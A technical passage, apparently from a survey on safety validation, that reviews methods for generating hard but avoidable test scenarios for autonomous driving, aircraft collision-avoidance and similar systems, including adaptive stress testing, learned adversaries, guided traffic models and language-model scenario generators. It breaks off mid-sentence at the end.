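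A planner's failure in a scenario doesn't prove that the scenario is unsolvable. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues tested a rule-based driving planner with many combinations of settings on scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded human driving. The recordings contain no collisions, so each scene had at least one safe route. Even with the best settings for each scene, the planner collided in 3.2% of them. A tester who used all these versions of the planner to check whether scenes could be solved would have wrongly rejected those scenes.

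The planner did worse in scenarios built to cause collisions. Every combination of settings failed in most of the scenarios in which another car hit the planner's car head-on or from behind. Rempe and colleagues traced many of these failures to the planner's inability to change lanes, which no change of settings could fix.

An expert's success also doesn't guarantee that an agent with less information could solve the scenario. Experts in driving simulators often read the exact position of every road user from the simulator's memory. If such an expert slows for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, its success shows only that the scenario can be solved by a driver that knows the pedestrian is there.

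STRIVE, a method from Rempe and colleagues, searches for a solution directly. A neural network trained on recorded traffic represents each vehicle's future movement as a short list of numbers. STRIVE first adjusts the surrounding vehicles' numbers until one of those vehicles collides with the tested car, favouring movements to which the network assigns high probability. It then keeps the other vehicles close to those paths and adjusts the tested car's numbers to find a route without a collision. If this search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

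STRIVE caused the rule-based planner to collide in 27.4% of the scenes it modified, up from 1.2% before modification. The second search found a solution for 86.8% of the new collisions. For a simpler target, which followed the recorded human path without reacting to anything, STRIVE caused collisions in 43.7% of scenes and found solutions for 82.4% of those collisions.

Some of the remaining collisions may have been avoidable, because the search might have missed a solution. Rempe and colleagues found that the search failed at the highest rate for collisions from behind, probably because a careless following driver often causes them. A car stopped in a queue, for example, may have no way to avoid being hit.

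Collisions caused by realistic attackers seem to be avoidable more often. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a method that directly adjusted one attacker's acceleration, without a learned model of traffic. Among scenes in which both methods caused a collision, the search solved 83.5% of STRIVE's scenarios and 73.4% of the other method's.

STRIVE can also accept scenarios that no driver could solve without knowing the future. Its search for a safe route uses the movements of every other vehicle over the next six seconds, so the tested car can start moving away from an attacker that has not yet done anything unusual. Such a route shows that a collision-free path existed, but a driver may have had no way of knowing to take it.

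### Learned regions and rules of thumb

A search for a solution needs a separate optimisation for every scenario. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead train a network to estimate in advance which situations a car can still escape. They define the *largest feasible region* as the set of states from which at least one policy can keep the car safe. Let h(s) be positive when state s breaks the safety rule and negative otherwise. The value of a state is then

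V*(s) = min over π of maxₜ h(sₜ),

where the maximum runs over all later steps. If V*(s) is zero or less, some policy can avoid every violation. If it is positive, none can.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 300,000 samples of simulated driving, then used it to restrict an adversary that controlled nearby vehicles. The adversary earned its usual reward while the tested car stayed inside the feasible region. Whenever the car left the region, the training objective instead favored actions that made the car's situation safer.

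In one simulated town, an expert driver collided in 37.5% of runs against an unrestricted adversary and in 5.0% against FREA. In another town, the rates were 30.0% and 5.7%. Subtracting a penalty from the adversary's reward when the car left the region worked less well, with collision rates of 11.3% in the first town and 24.3% in the second.

These figures do not show how many of the collisions that FREA eliminated were unavoidable. A better driver might have avoided some of them. Chen and colleagues measured how often the car was outside the feasible region in runs that ended in a collision, but they used the same learned region that had guided the adversary. An independent search for solutions would have been a stronger check.

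If nobody in the training data performed an emergency swerve, a network that learns the feasible region from that data may reject scenarios that only a swerve could solve. It may also accept impossible scenarios that are unlike anything in the data. Two thirds of the samples came from ordinary traffic, so the network may underestimate what a hostile driver can do next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. They also chose settings that kept the network's average value near zero, the boundary between feasible and infeasible, so where that boundary falls depends partly on tuning.

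A rule of thumb needs no training at all. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use language models to generate driving scenarios and then apply a simple rule to the resulting collisions. They examine the last two seconds before impact and call the collision avoidable if, at any moment, either of these conditions held:

- The car had at least 5 m of space to one side.
- The clear distance ahead exceeded v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres.

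At 20 m/s, the second condition requires 32.3 m. The rule allows no reaction time, so it counts some unavoidable collisions as avoidable, and checking every moment in the window can add more of these errors. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 m ahead of the car, which doesn't brake and hits them 1.25 seconds later. Two seconds before the collision, the pedestrian was still behind the van and the lane was clear. The collision would therefore count as avoidable under the rule, although the car could not have stopped once the pedestrian appeared.

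The rule can also be too strict. If a car travelling at 20 m/s runs into the back of one travelling at 18 m/s, the gap two seconds before contact is only 4 m. Braking gently, at 0.5 m/s², would prevent the collision. But the rule requires enough room to stop completely or 5 m of space to one side, so it may classify the collision as unavoidable.

Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds themselves and that the rule is only weak evidence of a correctable fault. The rule classified an average of 60% of their collisions as avoidable, with 40% in one experiment and 80% in another that used a different speed policy for the tested car. This average is not comparable with STRIVE's 86.8%, which counts solutions actually found.

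A tester can combine the tests, starting with those that need the least computing. A generous physical bound needs very little and can rule out some impossible scenarios. Reference drivers can then prove that others are solvable, and the tester can search for solutions to the rest. Some failures will still have neither a solution nor a proof of impossibility. The tester should keep these on a separate list, because they may include some of the target's worst faults.

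### Responding only after the threat is visible

Zeng and colleagues address the problem of solutions that anticipate an attack. Their method starts with a scene in which the tested car drives safely. It edits another vehicle's movements to create a threat, such as sharp braking or cutting in, while the tested car does not react. It then fixes the attacker's path and searches for a safe response for the tested car.

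The response can begin only after the attack becomes observable. If t* is the moment when visible signs of the attack begin and δ is the reaction delay, the car must repeat its original actions until

t_release = t* + δ.

Zeng and colleagues set δ to 0.6 seconds. For a braking attack, t* is the start of the first 0.4-second period in which the vehicle ahead decelerates at more than 2 m/s². For a cut-in, t* is the start of the first 0.4-second period in which the attacker is more than 0.5 m to one side of its starting position. The scenario is avoidable if the car can then stay on the road without a collision, not counting any in which another vehicle hits it from behind.

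The method chose the original actions before adding the attack, so they contain no information about it. Holding the car to them prevents an early escape. In 87% of 400 attempts without this restriction, the car left its original path before the attack became visible. In all 500 outputs of an earlier generator that adjusts all the vehicles together, the car reacted too early.

The delay is still fairly generous because it runs from the start of the 0.4-second period. A driver who needed the whole period to recognise the attack would have only 0.2 seconds left to respond.

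Even with this restriction, the optimiser knows the rest of the attacker's path once the response begins. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a check that doesn't use this knowledge, in which the car waits until the release and then brakes in its lane. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison, and none required braking harder than 2.0 m/s². Most of the scenarios were well within a car's limits, so a driver who reacted somewhat later could probably have avoided a collision in many of them too.

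The order of the two steps also matters. When Zeng and colleagues optimised the attack and the response together, the attacker chased the car as it tried to escape. In 41% of cut-in attempts, the attacker's new path would have hit the car if the car had not reacted, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. When they fixed the attack first, this happened in at most 1% of attempts. The scenarios that the joint method accepted were still avoidable.

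Zeng and colleagues checked their results with software that shared no code with the generator's own acceptance test. Of 204 scenarios that the generator accepted, 203 passed this check. The generator also rejected 81 scenarios that passed the check, so most of its errors were rejections of usable scenarios.

They then tested two learned driving planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 avoidable scenarios from each of two collections and on the unedited originals. They used a "reactive" planner as a reference on CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. Failure means an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. The brackets show 95% intervals.

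| Planner | Collection | Failure rate, unedited originals | Failure rate, avoidable scenarios | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | nuScenes | 0% (0–1) | 6% (2–10) | 5 (2–10) |
| Diffusion Planner | CommonRoad | 3% (0–7) | 13% (8–20) | 10 (3–18) |
| Flow Planner | nuScenes | 2% (0–5) | 17% (11–24) | 15 (9–21) |
| Flow Planner | CommonRoad | 4% (1–8) | 18% (8–28) | 15 (5–25) |
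| Reactive | CommonRoad | 1% (0–4) | 8% (3–14) | 7 (2–12) |

Every planner failed more often on the edited scenarios, and every interval for the difference excludes zero. Almost all the additional failures of the two learned planners were at-fault collisions with the attacker. These collisions are good evidence of faults in the planners, because simple braking would have prevented them. But the CommonRoad originals were unusually easy, because they used Diffusion Planner's own plans and excluded any that crashed or left the road.

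Failure rates also depend on how close the generated scenarios come to being unavoidable. In a further nuScenes test, Zeng and colleagues made the braking attacks more severe. On the 64 cases that remained valid, Flow Planner's failure rate rose by 29 percentage points (18–38), from 13% to 42%, while Diffusion Planner's rose by only 3 points (0–6), from 8% to 11%. The number of valid scenarios from 100 attempts fell from 73 to 64 because fewer of the harsher attacks were avoidable.

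### The competent and careful human driver

Regulators ask whether an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a good human driver, which is a narrower question than whether any policy could have avoided a collision. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can take over driving on motorways. The 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets numerical limits for some situations, such as a minimum following distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. Where no specific limit applies, it requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

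Annex 3 of the regulation includes driver models that help separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. In one model, designed for cut-ins, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

In the earlier example, this driver would travel 23 m before starting to brake and about 55 m before stopping. By that standard, a collision with the stationary obstacle would be unpreventable at 25, 35 and even 45 m. Yet an automated car with a reaction time of half a second could stop for the obstacle at 45 m, so a collision there would reveal a fault in the car even though the reference driver would also have crashed. Recording the longest reaction time at which each scenario remains solvable, here 0.71 seconds for braking, lets the tester judge the same failure by either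 standard.

The reference drivers are also imperfect models of good human driving. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes involving cut-ins, one of the regulation's models generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. A model that brakes only in an emergency also doesn't reproduce defensive driving, such as slowing down beside the parked van.

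UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The January draft still required such systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

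For this requirement, the draft relied on a *safety case* rather than a single number, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. In May, the UK proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they apply the human standard. The proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let them use a reference driver or an approach based on the system's behaviour.

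One of the new instruments, provisionally numbered UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

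## Searching: samplers, optimisers, learned adversaries and generative models

Once the tester has a scenario space, a score and a way to check solvability, the search runs in a loop. A program proposes a scenario, the simulator runs the target policy through it, and the result may influence the next proposal. Search methods differ in how much they learn from each result and in what they need from the simulator. Random sampling ignores the results and only needs a simulator that can start runs. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can learn from every step of every run, but it may need hundreds of thousands of runs.

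### Random sampling with a cheap filter

When failures are rare, a quick check before each simulation makes random sampling much more competitive. The tester draws a scenario from the distribution expected in use and roughly estimates its danger, for example by calculating how close a car and a pedestrian would come if both kept their current speed. The tester then simulates only the scenarios that look dangerous.

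Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 scenarios and a full run takes 30 seconds. The filter takes 0.01 seconds per scenario, rejects 99% of scenarios and keeps 90% of the failures. Finding one failure then takes about 11,100 draws on average, of which 111 reach the simulator, for a total of 57 minutes. Without the filter, the expected time is 83 hours.

The filter needs the scenario's parameters but no access to the target. However, the failures it rejects may all be of one kind. A filter that assumes constant speed could discard every scenario in which a pedestrian turns back halfway across, so the tester would never see the car fail in one. Running a small random sample of the rejected scenarios gives some protection against this. The filter can also be a learned failure predictor, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues.

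### Evolutionary and Bayesian optimisation

An optimiser uses earlier scores to choose later scenarios. An evolutionary algorithm might start with 50 random scenarios, run them and keep the ten with the highest scores. It makes the next 50 by combining parameters from these ten (the van's position from one, the step-out time from another) and changing some values slightly. Twenty rounds take 1,000 runs. Cross-entropy optimisation instead fits a probability distribution to the best scenarios and draws the next batch from it. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists this method alongside genetic algorithms.

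Bayesian optimisation suits simulators too slow for 1,000 runs. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untried scenario ξ, the model gives a predicted score μ(ξ) and an uncertainty σ(ξ). A common rule is to run the scenario with the highest

μ(ξ) + κσ(ξ),

where κ controls how much the search favours the unknown. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.3 ± 0.5 if the pedestrian steps out after 2 seconds and −1 ± 3 after 3 seconds. With κ = 1 the totals are 0.8 and 2, so the search tries 3 seconds. With κ = 0.3 they are 0.45 and −0.1, so it tries 2 seconds. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) builds a model of this general kind mainly to estimate the failure probability, and gets individual failures and the most likely failure along the way.

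Both methods need only one number at the end of each run, so they work on a complete black box. But some scores are hard to optimise. Corso and colleagues point out that a temporal-logic score can change abruptly, and that quantities with large numerical values can dominate it. If a requirement combines metres with radians, for example, its score may in effect measure only the metres.

Evolutionary search can also settle in one region, because combining scenarios that already resemble one another produces few new ones. Bayesian optimisation generally works best with up to about 20 parameters. The computation needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so 2,000 runs need about 1,000 times as much as 200.

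Neither method uses the order of events within a run. An early disturbance that brings two aircraft onto converging paths is useful in many different continuations, but an optimiser that receives only the final score has to rediscover this each time.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses the order of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a Markov decision process in which the adversary chooses a disturbance xₜ at every step. The disturbance might be a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. The state sₜ covers both the target and its surroundings, and a probability model p(xₜ | sₜ) describes how likely each disturbance is in ordinary operation.

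The model is there because an unrestricted adversary can nearly always cause a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the target's lane at the last moment, for example. AST therefore looks for the most probable path that ends in failure. With E for the set of failure states, the problem is to

maximise Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to s_end ∈ E.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The adversary receives:

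- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing

The miss distance guides the adversary until it finds a failure. After that, only the log-likelihood distinguishes one failing run from another, so the adversary searches for more probable failures rather than more severe ones.

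This ordering depends on a large enough gap between R_E and −d. If the gap is too small, a probable run that ends safely may give the adversary more reward than an improbable crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) prevented this in a pedestrian-crossing test by subtracting 100,000 from the reward when a run ended without a collision, plus 10,000 for each metre between the pedestrian and the car.

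### One large disturbance or five small ones

Suppose two disturbance sequences both make the car crash after 20 steps. In sequence A, one disturbance is 3 standard deviations (3 sigma) from the mean and the other 19 are zero. In sequence B, five disturbances are 1 sigma and the other 15 are zero. The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. With each disturbance measured in standard deviations, the log-likelihood of a sequence is

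log p = −(20/2) ln(2π) − ½ Σ xₜ².

The first term is −18.4 for both. The sum of squares is 9 for A and 5 for B, so the totals are −22.9 and −20.9. B is therefore about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as A, and AST would return B.

Without the bonus (R_E = 0), a run with no disturbances that missed the pedestrian by 3 metres would score −18.4 − 3 = −21.4. This is higher than A's score, so an adversary that had found only A would score higher by not crashing the car.

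A few large disturbances can be more probable than many small ones. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. One search found an 11-step sequence that pushed the aircraft off the taxiway, with a log-likelihood of −98.1. Another, limited to weaker disturbances, found a 26-step sequence with a log-likelihood of −125.8. The reported values fit a standard deviation of 0.01, so the first sequence has 11 disturbances of 4 sigma and the second has 26 of 2.8 sigma. The sums of squares are 176 and 204, which makes the shorter sequence more probable. Adding 15 steps without disturbances to match the longer sequence would lower its log-likelihood only to −111.9.

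Some versions of AST replace the log-likelihood with a simpler measure that can rank sequences in the wrong order. Koren and Kochenderfer penalise each step by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single Gaussian variable is the number of standard deviations from the mean. These distances sum to 3 for A and 5 for B, so the adversary would choose A, the less probable sequence. Squaring the distances before adding them restores the correct order when the variances are fixed.

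Even with the correct reward, the most probable path may not belong to the most probable kind of failure. Suppose a crash follows any disturbance of at least 3 sigma at one particular step, and also any sequence with at least 1 sigma at each of five particular steps. The single large disturbance has a probability of 0.00135, and the five smaller ones have a probability of 0.159⁵, or about 0.0001. The crash with one large disturbance is therefore about 13 times more probable, although B is still more probable than A as a single path. AST compares individual paths, whereas a failure rate depends on the total probability of all the paths that fail.

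### Searching with random seeds

Lee and colleagues could not see the internal state of the collision-avoidance software they tested, so they searched over the simulator's random seeds. At each step the adversary supplies a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from p(xₜ | sₜ). The simulator then returns the likelihood, whether a failure has occurred and the miss distance. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, the adversary can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

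The search algorithm is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which also powers many programs that play board games. Each node in the tree stands for a sequence of seeds. An iteration goes as follows:

1. The simulator resets, and the search starts at the root.
2. At a node with N previous visits, the search tries a new random seed if it has tried fewer than kN^α there. Otherwise it picks the existing seed x with the highest Q(x) + c√(ln N / N(x)), where Q(x) is the average return after that seed and N(x) the number of times the search has chosen it.
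3. On reaching a sequence that is not in the tree, the search adds it and completes the run with random seeds.
4. The search uses the rewards from the run to update the averages along the path, and saves the whole run if its return is the highest so far.

There are so many possible seeds that, without the limit in step 2, the search could try a new one on every visit and never learn which were good. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. The square-root term favours seeds that the search has rarely chosen.

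Each iteration requires one complete run. With seeds, the adversary also cannot slightly strengthen a gust that nearly caused a failure, as it could with direct control, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. They worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration's validation team. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

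The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The disturbances came from a statistical model of US radar data. Each pilot took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations per encounter. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found them in 25 of 100.

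Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time on the same laptop. Lee and colleagues compared time rather than the number of runs because tree search also spends time on its own calculations.

The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found at least one failing path, not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017% in almost six million encounters from the same radar-based model. For the 82 encounters in which the search found no failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

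Several failures involved bad timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued its instructions but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. With three aircraft, the search also found a coordination fault. The systems exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft will climb and which will descend, but in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, followed identical instructions and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

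Other failures were less useful. In some, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass, leaving the system too little time to prevent a near-collision. The log-likelihood lowers the adversary's reward for such cases but does not exclude them, so AST results still need a solvability check.

### Finding failures that another system avoids

*Differential adaptive stress testing* looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. Developers can use it to check whether a new version has introduced faults that the old one did not have. Lee and colleagues run two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. With superscripts 1 and 2 for the two systems, the total reward is

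G = [R_E or −d⁽¹⁾] − [R_E or −d⁽²⁾] + Σₜ (log p⁽¹⁾ + log p⁽²⁾),

where each bracket takes the value R_E if that system fails and the negative miss distance if it does not. The adversary does best when the first system fails, the second stays well clear of failure and both paths are probable. The baseline has much the same role as a reference policy in an estimate of regret.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000.

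| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near-collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The encounter counts are the better comparison because several paths from one encounter may be small variations on the same failure. Both columns agree with earlier random simulations in which ACAS X was safer. The individual cases also revealed a trade-off in ACAS X's later warnings, which reduce unnecessary alerts but leave less time to respond than TCAS does when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

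A baseline that survives is good evidence that the failure was avoidable, but not proof. Once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different disturbances. TCAS may therefore have avoided a near-collision partly because the other pilot flew differently. Replaying the exact disturbances against the baseline would settle the question.

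### Deep reinforcement learning as the solver

Tree search finds a path from one starting situation, whereas an adversary trained by deep reinforcement learning learns a policy that can work from many. Gleave and colleagues' wrestling and football opponents were trained this way, as were the adversaries that later beat strong Go programs. In each iteration, the adversary plays a batch of runs against the fixed target, and the training algorithm adjusts the adversary's network to make disturbances followed by high returns more likely.

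Koren and Kochenderfer trained an adversary that controlled a pedestrian's movement and the errors in a car's sensors. The adversary used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, so it needed only the starting conditions and its own previous action, without access to the simulator's state. They trained it over a continuous range of starting positions and speeds, with the car starting between 26 and 44 metres from the crossing.

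To compare methods, they divided the range into 32 regions. Tree search from the centre of each region found collisions in 21. A single trained adversary, shared across the regions, found collisions from 25 of the same centres, and in all 32 regions when it could also try other starting points within each one. Separate recurrent adversaries, each trained for one centre, found collisions from 30. The shared adversary therefore missed some collisions that the specialised ones found, although its collisions were less extreme on average by the Mahalanobis measure.

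It converged after about 100 batches. The paper gives the batch size as 1,000 runs but also as 500,000 steps, which would be 10,000 runs of the maximum length. Training therefore took at least 100,000 runs, which is practical only in a fast simulator. In the taxiing experiment by Julian and colleagues, tree search took 1 to 6 hours, while deep Q-learning, another reinforcement-learning method, took 24 to 36 hours.

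That experiment also shows the value of searching over sequences. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. At one intermediate disturbance strength, pushing the steering constantly in one direction did not make the aircraft leave the taxiway, so the adversary turned it right and then sharply left, building up a swing that carried it off the edge. The network was easiest to fool when the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gaps between the painted dashes.

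Julian and colleagues made the search manageable by letting the adversary choose only the strength and direction of each disturbance. A verification tool with full access to the network then computed the image change that would alter the steering most. When they instead used the best of 5,000 random image changes, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres, half the distance that counted as a failure.

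Learned adversaries are also used beyond cars and aircraft. *CCLab* (2026) places one in the control loop of congestion controllers, the programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network, to test both learned and hand-written controllers. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversary to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary chooses intermediate waypoints instead of a rudder angle at every moment, so it makes fewer decisions, and its reward discourages abrupt turns. After training on many traffic situations, it could also be useful against a different version of the collision-avoidance system, so one training run could serve several tests.

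*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) names two general weaknesses of AST. It needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, because an unrealistic p(xₜ | sₜ) makes the "most likely" failure meaningless. It can also settle on a failure that is only locally optimal. When the first failure is many steps away, the adversary may find none. The backward algorithm makes such distant failures easier to find by starting the search near the end of a known run.

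### Guided models of traffic

Disturbing each vehicle separately often produces traffic that no group of drivers would create. Methods such as STRIVE instead use a generative model trained on recorded driving, which starts from plausible joint movements, and the tester pushes it towards dangerous ones. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates vehicle paths by starting from random noise and removing it in stages.

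If q(x) is the model's distribution over traffic movements, guidance aims to sample from

p(x) ∝ q(x) e^(−βE(x)),

where the *energy* E(x) is low for the kind of event the tester wants and β sets the strength of the push. For a cut-in, the energy is the attacker's average squared distance from the centre of the tested car's lane. In a guided step, the network first predicts the noise-free paths from the noisy ones. The program computes the energy of the attacker's predicted path and shifts its positions in the direction that lowers the energy. The sampler then continues to the next, less noisy stage. Pal and colleagues use 20 stages and apply guidance only in the later ones. They generate new paths as the simulation proceeds, so the attacker can respond to the tested car.

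The method needs gradients from the traffic model and the energy function but not from the target, which can stay a black box. Pal and colleagues tested two driving planners on 25 scenes in which another car cut in and braked. The rate of at-fault collisions rose from 4% without an attacker to 23% for one planner and 26% for the other. That three-point gap amounts to less than one scene. The planners' overall driving scores differed more, with the planner that scored higher in ordinary traffic falling from 84.7 to 54.0 and the other from 80.5 to 67.3.

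People chose both the scenes and the attackers by hand, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced bias. The choice of guidance energy also affects whether the target car can avoid a crash. Guidance that minimised the time to collision tended to aim the attacker at the car's current position, causing sudden or unavoidable crashes. Aiming at where the car would be slightly later gave the car more time to react.

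This kind of guidance does not learn from the target's failures. The cut-in energy is just as low when the target handles the manoeuvre well, so the method produces difficult events of a chosen type, and the tester has to check which ones make the target fail. The traffic model also limits what the search can find. It assigns little probability to behaviour missing from the recordings, and guiding it strongly towards such behaviour can make the movements unrealistic.

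### Language models that revise their proposals

A language model can propose scenarios in words or code and revise them after reading the results. In Teach-to-Crash, by Ghazal and colleagues, two hostile cars move around the tested car on a grid of eight positions. A scenario consists of 24 numbers, which give each hostile car's position and speed in each of six ten-second periods. With speeds in whole miles per hour, there are about 10³² possible scenarios.

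In each iteration, a small language model called the Student writes ten scenarios from a prompt that includes the ten most recent results. A program discards malformed scenarios, corrects values outside the allowed range, and sends the rest to the CARLA driving simulator. The method then computes the collision rate and the average time to collision over the last ten runs. If either measure has not reached its target (90% and 12 seconds) and has not improved enough, a more capable model called the Teacher writes a line of advice for the next batch. The advice might be to have one car cut in from the front while the other blocks the way out.

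Ghazal and colleagues compared this loop with two other methods. PAFOT is a genetic algorithm that searches the same kind of grid. ChatScene uses a language model to turn written descriptions into scenarios but does not revise them after seeing the results. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the tested car at two speed settings, and each method had ten runs at each setting. The published rates imply similar but unequal budgets of about 450 scenarios per run for Teach-to-Crash, 475 for PAFOT and 384 for ChatScene.

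| Average over both speed settings | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Average time to collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Reported collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | Under 46 |
| Distinct colliding scenarios per run | 404 | 246 | 244 |

Teach-to-Crash had the highest hit rate at both speeds. PAFOT's apparent lead in collisions per hour is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. At the lower speed, PAFOT's collisions came an average of 25 seconds into the run. That allows at most 3,600/25 = 144 collisions per hour, even if every run ends in one, but the reported figure is 197. The hit rates, collision times and 60-second limit on each run imply a rate of about 91 per hour for PAFOT at both speeds, compared with 155 and 141 for Teach-to-Crash.

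The criterion for distinct scenarios is also loose. Two collisions count as different if one car has a different position, or a speed in a different 10 mph band, in any of the six periods, so many "distinct" scenarios could expose the same fault.

There is little evidence that the Teacher helped. At the higher speed, 90.8% of the scenarios written after its advice caused collisions, compared with 92.6% of those the Student wrote without advice. This comparison is unfair to the Teacher, which intervenes only when the search has stalled. Running the whole search without the Teacher would have been a better test. The Teacher was meant to be used infrequently, but its advice preceded 78% of scenarios at the higher speed and 90% at the lower speed.

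Ghazal and colleagues did not report computing time or the cost of the language models, so the comparison covers only simulation budgets. They used two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, so the results are little evidence of what stronger models could do.

Do and colleagues argue that language models used as searchers tend to propose accidents that are plausible in general but may have nothing to do with the particular target's weaknesses. Some proposals also do not run, or require movements no vehicle could make. Teach-to-Crash discards malformed scenarios without feeding the error back to the Student, which may then repeat it. Do and colleagues' method, SPHINX, repairs or replaces proposals that will not run, that break the laws of physics or that make other traffic break the rules. It also rejects valid scenarios that no longer test the weakness they were written for.

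### Choosing a method

The size of the scenario space and the cost of a run narrow the choice considerably. The boundaries in the table are rough.

| Scenario space | Runs take a second or less | Runs take a minute or more |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 numbers | Filtered random sampling, then evolutionary search | Bayesian optimisation |
| A disturbance at every step | Tree search for one starting situation, reinforcement learning for many | Replace the disturbances with a few waypoints, then use Bayesian optimisation |
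| Several vehicles that must move realistically together | Guided traffic model, with an optimiser choosing the scene and the type of event | Guided traffic model on a few selected scenes |
| Road layouts and sequences of events that are hard to express as numbers | Language model for the outline, evolutionary search for the details | Language model that revises after each batch |

At 30 seconds per run on one machine, 200 runs of Bayesian optimisation take less than two hours, 2,000 iterations of tree search take about 17 hours, and training a reinforcement-learning adversary for 100,000 runs takes 35 days. Training the adversary can still be worthwhile if the tester can run many simulators in parallel or expects to use it on several versions of the target.

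The method the table recommends may not suit the available failure signal. If the simulator reports only pass or fail and failures are very rare, evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation and AST have almost nothing to learn from at first. The tester should then try to compute a margin from the recorded positions and speeds. If that is impossible, filtered random sampling or scenarios proposed by a language model may produce a first failure, and an optimiser can then search around it.

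Plain random sampling is worth a small part of the budget before any other method is tried. If it finds plenty of failures, a complicated search may be unnecessary, and if not, it gives a baseline for judging the search. Ghazal and colleagues did not include random sampling on their grid, where two hostile cars start next to the target, so it is unclear how much of their 91% hit rate came from the language models and how much from the grid.

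## Scheduling difficulty by starting from weaker versions of the target

A search that learns from failures has few examples to learn from when the target rarely fails. With the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested, an optimiser could run about 275,000 episodes, as many as in all of training, and find only two or three falls. An adversary that loses every game likewise has no wins to learn from.

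One solution is to start the search on a weaker version of the target, which fails more often, and move towards the target as the search improves. This *stand-in* can be an earlier *checkpoint* (a copy of the policy saved during training), a copy with random noise added to its actions, or a copy with less computing time per decision. The target stays fixed, and only the target's failures count as results. The method depends on weak versions failing in ways related to the target's failures.

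### Predicting failures from training records

Uesato and colleagues call their version a continuation approach. It works as follows:

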